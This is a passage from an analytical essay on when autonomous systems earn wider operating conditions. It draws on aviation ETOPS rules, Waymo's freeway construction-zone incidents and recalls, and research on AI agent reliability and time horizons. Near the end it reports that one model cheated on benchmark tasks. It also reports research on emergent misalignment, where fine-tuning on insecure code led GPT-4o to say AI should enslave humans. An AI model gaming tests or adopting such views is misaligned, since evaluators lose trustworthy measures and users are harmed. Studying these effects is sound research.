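| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 1.25 billion |

The permitted distance doubled, but the calculated risk fell by more than 90%, because it depends on the square of the shutdown rate, which had fallen. Single shutdowns were also common enough to count, so regulators could estimate the risk of a double failure without waiting for one. Evidence could sometimes come from tests instead of airline service. The Boeing 777 received approval for 180 minutes when it entered service in 1995, after a long test programme designed for that purpose.

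The calculation is wrong if both engines share a fault, so the rules also restrict having one mechanic do the same work on both engines during a single visit. Regulators can also shorten the permitted distance. In 2018, after cracks appeared in the compressor blades of some Rolls-Royce engines, they cut the limit for Boeing 787s with those engines from 330 minutes to 140. They feared that after one engine failed, a long flight at high power could make the other fail.

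Developers of cars and agents could copy part of this method. A company could set a limit in advance on the rate of some frequent, minor failure, such as changes that people have to reverse, and give its agent more access only when the rate falls below that limit. This works only if the minor failure is linked to the disaster the company wants to prevent as directly as the shutdown of one engine is to the loss of both. Disengagements, for example, have no such proven link to serious crashes.

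### The case for widening

Defenders of staged deployment can argue that its whole purpose is to widen the permitted conditions. A company starts in easy conditions to learn enough for harder ones, and some evidence about a new city can come only from driving there. If Waymo had stayed at two million miles a week instead of growing to four million, and people had driven the other miles, there would have been about 23 more serious crashes a year, based on Waymo's estimate of how many its cars prevent.

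There are reasons to widen permitted conditions besides preventing crashes. The CPUC received 29 letters in support of Waymo's latest expansion, including from organisations for blind people and from Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Anthropic similarly argues that models working as agents can already handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That rate is far too low for unattended work on anything important.

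These are good reasons to widen the permitted conditions, but each step still needs evidence. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News that driverless cars should meet a higher standard before they come into widespread use. Twin-engine aircraft had to meet a demanding standard under ETOPS, which still opened most of the world's ocean routes to them.

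### Who can narrow the conditions again

A mistake in widening the permitted conditions matters less if someone can reverse it quickly. In California, both the DMV and local emergency officials can restrict driverless cars. Under the state's April 2026 rules, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather without suspending its whole permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must avoid, and the company then has two minutes to order its cars out.

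The DMV can also revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define this term. Companies need new approval for seven kinds of change, and have to submit a safety case. The safety case matters more than the required mileage, 50,000 miles for a light vehicle at each stage of testing, because even a fleet with five times the human rate of injury crashes in Waymo's cities would have nearly a 40% chance of driving that far without one.

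The company itself can usually act fastest. In its permit statement, Waymo reserves the right to adjust operating conditions at any time, and it did so when it closed freeways and flood-prone roads to its cars. But the statement on file in August 2026 still covered freeways and all rain because Waymo had imposed these restrictions itself, and a company can lift its own restrictions without asking anyone.

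AI agents don't need a comparable permit, so regulators have no permit to restrict. A developer can tighten the default settings for every user with one update, which is faster than a vehicle recall. But much of the widening happens in settings that users and their employers control, and the developer may not be able to see it. Anthropic can't reliably group its business customers' requests into sessions, or tell whether a person reviews the agent's work later. If it decided that no agent should issue large refunds on its own, it would struggle to find all the agents that do. Users can also switch to a more permissive product, and a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

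Narrowing the conditions also becomes harder with time. If the shop that raised its refund limit to $5,000 has moved its refund staff to other jobs, it cannot return to $50 overnight without leaving customers waiting. By contrast, a city that loses its driverless taxis for a week still has buses, other taxis and people who can drive.

Anthropic advises governments not to require a human to approve every action, since this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Its own data on routine approvals supports this. It prefers to ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. But an inspector would find it hard to judge whether someone could intervene, and much easier to check what an agent can access.

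Deployers could make narrowing the default by giving new permissions an expiry date. For example, an agent would lose its login to a live database after a month unless somebody renewed it. People might renew permissions without checking, so it would be better to base renewal on a measure such as the share of the agent's changes that people had to reverse that month.

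## Does safe driving in narrow conditions carry over to wider ones?

A company that widens its permitted conditions usually has a long record in the old conditions and almost none in the new ones. It can rely on the old record only if performance in narrow conditions predicts performance in wider ones (premise 5). Waymo has widened its conditions in two ways, by expanding to new cities and by driving on freeways. Its cars have done well in the newer cities for which there are figures. On freeways they kept driving into construction zones, and in November 2026 California ordered them off freeways.

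### Transfer of skill and transfer of evidence

Transfer is how well performance in one set of conditions predicts performance in another. Skill can transfer, meaning that the car drives well in the new conditions, and so can evidence, meaning that the old record gives people good reason to believe it will.

A self-driving car can be able to drive safely in new conditions long before anyone can show that it does. Waymo's cars may have driven as well on their first day in Atlanta as they do now, but there was no Atlanta record yet to prove it. The opposite case is the dangerous one, where people accept the record from narrower conditions as evidence, widen the conditions, and then discover that the cars don't drive as safely in them.

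There can be good reasons to expect driving skill to transfer. When Waymo opened freeways to passengers, it used the same software and sensors as on city streets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). A system that can track a cyclist in traffic can presumably track a truck. But this argument from design doesn't show how often the car fails on a freeway. Statistical methods for reusing old evidence don't show this either, because the assessor's confidence in the new conditions has to come from something other than the old record.

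### How an overall rate can hide a bad one

Suppose a share *w* of a fleet's driving now takes place in the new conditions. Its overall failure rate is

*r* = (1 − *w*) × *r*(old) + *w* × *r*(new)

The existing record measures only *r*(old). If *w* is small, *r* stays close to *r*(old) even when *r*(new) is terrible.

Waymo's record on surface streets is about 0.011 serious-injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. Imagine that freeways make up 5% of its driving and that the cars have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles there, 19 times their rate on streets. The overall rate is then

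0.95 × 0.011 + 0.05 × 0.21 ≈ 0.021

The overall rate is double the old one, but still 90% below the benchmark. Someone who saw only that rate would think the fleet was excellent and would not know that one kind of road was much more dangerous than the rest.

Only miles in the new conditions can measure *r*(new). By the rule of three, 5 million freeway miles without a serious crash would rule out rates above 0.6 per million miles, nearly three times the human benchmark of 0.21. Showing a rate below that benchmark would take about 14 million such miles. The 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by June 2026 don't reduce that requirement unless someone can argue that freeways resemble the streets where Waymo drove.

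The time needed to drive 14 million miles on freeways depends on *w*. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so it would take about 16 months if 5% of those miles were on freeways, and about 18 weeks if 20% were. The benchmark also comes from surface streets. Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, so people may well have fewer serious crashes per mile on them, and a lower benchmark takes longer to beat. If the human rate on freeways were 0.1, the cars would have to drive 30 million miles without a serious crash to beat it.

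### From Phoenix to Atlanta

The best evidence for premise 5 comes from Waymo's newer cities. Waymo publishes crash rates for five areas and compares each with a separate benchmark for human drivers, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. The figures below run to the end of June 2026. The expected numbers of serious crashes are calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages.

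| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark | Reduction | Serious crashes, Waymo | Serious crashes expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1 | 9.5 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 2 | 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0 | 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0 | 3.6 |
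| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 0 | 1.9 |

Austin and Atlanta account for only 11% of the miles, so they can serve as a rough test of the crash rate in the other three cities. Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles together had 0.68 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, Austin would have had about 14 injury crashes and Atlanta about 6. They had about 11 and 7.

That close match would be hard to explain if the cars had learned only the streets of Phoenix and San Francisco. But the comparison relies on hindsight, because many of the miles in the older cities were driven in the same months and with the same software as those in the newer ones. A forecaster before the Austin launch would have had only the earlier record.

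Waymo's crash rate carried over better than its percentage advantage over human drivers. Applying the 90% reduction from San Francisco to Los Angeles would give about 0.25 injury crashes per million miles there, but the actual rate was more than three times that. Across the five areas, Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Some of the variation in the human benchmark may come from reporting, since Waymo acknowledges that the share of crashes not reported to the police may differ from place to place.

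Serious injuries are harder to judge because they are rarer. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of no serious crashes so far would be about 3% in Austin and about 15% in Atlanta. By the rule of three, Waymo needs nearly 14 million miles without a serious crash in Atlanta to show that its rate there is below the human one, and it has driven 8.6 million. For injuries of any severity, half a million miles without an injury crash would have been enough.

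These comparisons also cover just five of the roughly 15 areas where Waymo was carrying passengers by November 2026, because it publishes them only for areas where its cars have driven enough miles. None of the five gets much snow, so the record can't show how the cars would perform in a northern winter.

Waymo also claims, more generally, that every good crash result builds confidence that its approval process will work in new areas. Results in Austin and Atlanta support that claim for city streets. Waymo's freeway service went through the same process.

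### Freeways, from the launch to the June recall

On November 12, 2025, Waymo began offering some passengers freeway rides at all hours in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It relied on more than its city record. Its cars had driven on California's freeways for years before the public could ride on them, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo had also prepared them for freeway conditions, including rare ones, in simulation and on closed courses. If a car needed to pull over, it would try to leave the freeway and stop on a nearby road.

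The first recorded entries into construction zones came five months later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, lists one on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19, all in Phoenix. The cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them.

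On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. They were already on the freeway and drove between the cones separating an open lane from a closed one. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes.

On June 8, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those with its fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters it had "identified an area of improvement" and had voluntarily restricted its freeway driving. Waymo began installing new software on June 16, started to return to freeways on June 25, and had updated every car by June 29. The return was probably gradual, because Holt's *Waymos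 are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) still described it as just beginning on July 29.

### Why a car might choose a closed lane

According to the recall report, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), said the car "started freaking out" near where several lanes merged.

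A simplified model shows how either cause leads to the same mistake. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs such choices, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a car sees a hazard ahead and can either stay in its lane or move into the next one, which may be closed. It moves if

*p* × *Z* < *h*

Here *p* is the car's estimate of the chance that the next lane is closed, *Z* is the penalty its software attaches to entering a closed lane, and *h* is the expected harm from staying where it is. Suppose *h* is 2 and *Z* is 50. If the car puts *p* at 90%, the left side is 45 and it stays in its lane. If it fails to recognise the cones and puts *p* at 3%, the left side is 1.5 and it moves. But a car that recognises the cones will also move if its designers have set the penalty too low. With *p* at 90% and *Z* at 2, the left side is only 1.8.

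On a city street, the car with the low penalty is going slowly and can brake for the hazard, so *h* might be only 0.5. The left side is still 1.8, so the car stays out of the closed lane. The same flawed software behaves correctly on the street and wrongly on the freeway, and no number of street miles would expose the flaw.

Waymo's software fix was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in such a zone, which limits the damage if the other two changes fail. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures beforehand and to let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one.

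### The return to freeways and California's order

The repair did not stop the incidents. Rivers, citing Waymo's later recall documents, reports eight more in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5.

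The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to get past a police traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind it, usually so that somebody can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

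Also on November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes, according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Rivers dates this to November 9.

On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways because "recurring incursions" into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18 (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, for commercial service and testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

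The order became public on November 17. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other freeway markets too, although California has no authority outside the state. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the markets as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person is directing traffic. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo had finished the update for that problem on November 6.

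Reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488, counting both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871. The June recall, which covered only the fifth generation, was also for 3,871 vehicles, so the report probably repeated that figure.

At the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent remedy for closed freeway lanes. Its interim remedy was to stay off freeways, though it continues to test on them with a trained specialist in the car. The DMV has given no date for lifting the order and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

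### How much the absence of collisions shows

Waymo emphasises that the Route 101 entries caused no collisions or injuries, and it reports none from the other closed-lane events in the November recall. A car that enters a closed lane but still avoids everything in it has kept some of its driving skill. Hogan, who supports the pause, also doubts that the car at the traffic break would have done much harm.

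But the November recall covers only 11 entries. If each entry carried a one in four chance of a collision, there would still be about a 4% chance of no collisions in 11 entries, so the record rules out little except a very high risk. This calculation also assumes that the entries were independent, and they may not have been, since the three cars on Route 101 entered the same closure. The possible harm is also severe, because the people behind the cones are often on foot and don't expect traffic.

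Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV saw a pattern. The filings describe at least 24 entries: six in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area in May, and 11 in the autumn. The 13 before the June repair came in the 27 weeks after the freeway launch, and the other 11 in the 20 weeks after the restart, or about one every two weeks in both periods. The rate per mile may still have fallen because the fleet was growing, but outsiders can't tell without Waymo's freeway mileage. The number of closures the cars passed correctly would be more useful than the mileage.

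The DMV has the stronger case on the point that matters most for premise 5. Waymo made changes after the Phoenix entries, again in June, and again on November 6, and after each change its cars still drove into closed lanes. The company's confidence that it had fixed the problem was therefore weak evidence that it had, whatever the true rate was.

The crash comparison would not have included any of this, because it excludes freeways and doesn't count entries without a collision. A regulator who waited for crash data would have had nothing to act on until somebody was hurt.

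### What separates a new city from a new road type

A fleet's failure rate in any conditions depends on the situations it meets:

*r* = Σ *f*ₛ × *q*ₛ

Here *f*ₛ is how many times per mile the car meets situation *s*, such as a left turn across traffic, and *q*ₛ is the chance that it fails in that situation. The frequency is easy to measure, since a few weeks of supervised driving will show how often a car has to turn left in Atlanta. The chance of failure is hard to measure because failures are rare.

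A new city mostly changes how often the cars meet each situation. It may have more cyclists, fewer hills or wider junctions, but the cars have handled nearly all of these before. The developer can take the chance of failure in each situation from the cars' record in earlier cities, count how often each situation occurs in the new city, and forecast the overall failure rate before the first driverless mile there. This would explain why results from the older cities predicted those in Austin and Atlanta so well.

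A new road type adds situations for which the old record has no *q*ₛ. Waymo's cars had met plenty of cones on city streets, but a coned lane at 65 mph is a different problem from one at 25 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car slowing at 5 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 84 metres from 65 mph, so it has to recognise the closure from much farther away. Stopping in the lane, often an acceptable response on a street, can itself cause a crash on a freeway, so the car has to weigh hazards against each other that it could previously deal with by braking.

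The distinction between a new city and a new road type isn't always clear. Snow would make a new city more like a new road type. Floods in San Antonio exposed a weakness that Waymo's years in Phoenix and San Francisco had not. Road type also played a part there, as the fault occurred on "higher speed roadways", according to NHTSA's report on the flood recall.

In response to the California order, Waymo stopped freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin over incidents in the Bay Area, but kept carrying passengers on surface streets everywhere. It evidently judged that the problem was with freeway driving rather than with one region. Every car runs much the same software, so a failure in one city reveals a flaw that cars in other cities probably share. A clean record in one city is weaker evidence about the others, because cars may meet conditions there that they haven't faced before.

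Engineers have to judge whether two situations are really the same, because statistics can't settle it. Someone who classes every coned lane as "construction" will conclude that the earlier driving record applies, but someone who separates coned lanes by speed and by whether the car can safely stop will conclude that it doesn't.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

It was fairly easy to guess that trouble would appear at freeway closures, although nobody outside Waymo, and perhaps nobody inside, could have predicted the particular flaw. Closures are routine on freeways, and the authorities plan many of them in advance. Apple's test drivers were taking over from the software at construction zones years earlier.

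Hogan instead argues that driving is partly social, and that the cars do well under normal conditions but struggle when people improvise, as police do in a traffic break or when directing traffic by hand. The variations are endless, and Hogan expects Waymo to solve them one at a time as it meets them. This explanation seems right about the traffic break, which many human drivers also find baffling the first time. It is less convincing about the construction zones, because a row of cones is a standard signal and the Phoenix cars drove past signs marking the ramp as closed.

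Years of supervised freeway driving before the launch evidently didn't prevent the problem. One possible reason is that the tests contained too few closures. Suppose a car wrongly enters one closed lane in every 200 it passes. A test with 100 closures has only a 39% chance of revealing this, however many millions of miles of open freeway it also covers. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 200 takes about 600 closures without an entry. Another possible reason is that the specialist in the car would have taken the wheel when the car drifted towards the cones. Waymo would have to replay the event in simulation to see where the car would have gone.

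By late April 2026, six Waymo cars had entered construction zones in Phoenix, so it was foreseeable that cars might also enter them in other ways. Waymo improved its handling of closures, but four weeks after its review began, seven cars drove in between the cones. A stricter rule would have kept passengers off freeways until the cars had passed tests at several hundred real or staged closures, at freeway speed and in merging traffic, with a specialist ready to brake. The DMV can now require such a test before reopening the freeways, and counting closures would be a better measure than counting miles.

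## Does an AI agent's success on narrow tasks carry over to wider ones?

Waymo's cars carried their skill over to new cities but not to freeway closures. Companies rely on a similar transfer when, for example, they let an AI agent that has reset passwords without trouble start approving refunds. Its record with passwords supports that change only if three things carry over: the ability to do the new work, the reliability to do it every time, and good conduct, which means keeping to the rules and not deceiving or harming people. An agent can have one without the others. It might get a difficult refund right one day and wrong the next, or calculate every refund correctly but approve some that the company forbids.

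### From benchmarks to freelance projects

Developers usually measure ability with benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with clear instructions and, often, answers that software can check. Paid work is usually less clearly specified and harder to check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

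Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgement because detailed checklists were often insufficient, as work could satisfy the items and still fall below a professional standard.

Mazeika and colleagues tested six agents, and the best, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Many failures were basic, such as some videos that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when that meant inspecting a 3D building or playing through a game.

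In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. The table compares it with three other models, using figures from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 56.3% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 69.9% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 41.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% |
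| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 41.3% |

Of these four models, Fable 5.2 scored highest on every test, so some ability evidently carries over from benchmarks to freelance work. But the size of its lead on benchmarks was a poor guide to its lead on freelance work. Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by only two percentage points at using a computer, yet it completed almost twice as many freelance projects. The difference remains when the results are compared as odds, which account for the limited room for improvement near 100%. Fable 5.2's odds of success were about 1.2 times those of Opus 5.5 on the computer test and 2.6 times on the freelance projects.

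Fable 5.2 still fails 59% of the projects. Some of these failures probably come from the length of the work, but length can't explain all of them. METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that recreated complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks. Those agents had an exact target, which was to match the original program's behavior. A client can't specify an attractive logo that precisely.

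More recent tests also suggest that agents' ability carries over more easily to longer work than to work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 could solve some software tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, however, the same model made poor choices about how to measure success and which information mattered.

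The gap is closing quickly. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the odds that the best agent would complete a freelance project doubled about every 2.6 months. If that continued, the automation rate would pass 90% in late summer 2027. This forecast rests on only two data points, which is a weak basis, and the remaining projects are presumably harder. The index also excludes projects that require dealing with a client or working in a team, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that agents can do those.

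### Succeeding every time

A company that leaves an agent unattended needs it to succeed every time, not just once. Researchers therefore measure the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is *p*ᵏ. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

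Tasks differ, though, so the overall figure is an average over *N* tasks:

(1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢᵏ

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance of success on task *i*. Suppose the agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. Its success rate on a single attempt is 90%, and so is its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a randomly chosen task. If it instead had a 90% chance on every task, independently on each attempt, the chance of eight in a row would be 43%.

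If an agent always fails at the same tasks, a company can find and exclude them, leaving an agent that almost never fails. Excluding tasks doesn't help if the agent fails at random. Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

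In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks, running each model five times on each task. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that involve searching the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks whose answer keys had passed checks.

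The researchers score the consistency of outcomes as the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. Consistency was low for every model, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the developer allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so a company has to read the score alongside the success rate.

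Rabanser and colleagues combine scores for an agent's consistency, how well it copes with changes in its surroundings, and how well it can tell when it is wrong. The combined score improved moderately over the 24 months on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks make consistent behaviour easier. If so, a company that moves an agent from structured to open-ended work can't assume that it will stay as reliable.

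Two of their detailed findings bear on what happens when conditions widen:

- Agents coped well when the researchers deliberately made some of their tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. An agent that works well with one department's standard forms may therefore struggle with customers who describe the same problem in their own words.
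- On τ-bench, newer models became better at telling their successes from their failures. On GAIA they did not noticeably improve, and some of the newest got worse. This ability matters for any fallback in which an agent passes difficult cases to a person, because the agent first has to recognise that a case is difficult.

These results predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, and on a benchmark with 26 tasks, a single task changes the success rate by nearly four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues conclude from the results that agents with more autonomy should be required to be more reliable, and this advice doesn't depend on the exact scores. An agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but it can't safely replace that person.

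### How long a task an agent can finish

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do each task, records how long they take, and then runs an agent on the same task six times. It fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)^β]

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1, and less if β is smaller. The agent usually works several times faster than the person, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean it can run unattended for 12 hours.

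Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. These figures come from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

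The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had very few tasks that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time by less than 10%.

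METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although someone who lets an agent act alone on important work would probably care about it most. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extrapolating from the 50% horizon instead requires a theory of how agents fail.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls with task length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a task is a series of steps and any of them can end the attempt, the agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task gets longer by *h*, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, as with radioactive decay. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of *h*.

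Ord has since concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes this change of mind and cites work by Hamilton that fits a more general curve:

chance of success = 0.5^((*t* / *h*)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives Ord's original model, while a lower κ means failures are concentrated early. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. The table applies both versions to a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

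| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate (κ = 1) | Longest task, declining failure rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6 minutes |

If Hamilton's curve holds for short tasks, restricting an agent to them improves its reliability much less than the half-life model predicts. A company that needed 99% success would have to limit this agent to 6-minute tasks instead of 35-minute ones.

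Zhao shows that one can't tell from such a curve whether the failure rate really declines within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 50 hours. The agent succeeds at about 85% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant failure rate, it would succeed at 19% of ten-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds at 45% because it still completes most of the easy ones. The failure rate appears to decline even though it is constant for each kind of task.

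Running the same task repeatedly shows whether it is consistently easy or hard for an agent. Zhao reports that in METR's data, an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. From these repeated runs, Zhao finds no clear evidence that any model's failure rate declines within a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, there is some evidence against a decline, but it depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

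How a company can best reduce an agent's failures depends on what causes them. If failures build up over the course of a task, the company can split work into short pieces and check each one. If certain tasks are too hard for the agent, the company would do better to identify and exclude those tasks, whatever their length.

An AI agent's success at one task length can also be a poor guide to its success at another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. A good record on 3-minute tasks therefore supports a move to 30-minute tasks much better than a good record on 30-minute tasks supports a move to 5-hour tasks, although the length increases tenfold in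 both cases.

A time horizon can be a poor predictor of success on a different sort of work, as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index show. Half of those projects take under 11.5 hours. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, so it should succeed at more than half of projects that short. That would be more than a quarter of the index even if it failed at every longer project, but it completed only 20.8%. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

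The developers' own records support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. The horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on a broader index, so the ratios are rough, but it is hard to imagine an error large enough to close the gap.

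### Training on one task that changes conduct elsewhere

Companies often fine-tune a model for a narrow job, which means training it further on examples of that job. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that this can make the model behave badly on subjects the examples don't cover, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user. The model then began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code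 therefore seems to matter less than what it implies about the character of someone who would secretly supply it.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it by training GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and personal finance. Each set of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder for reviewers to catch when they screen training data.

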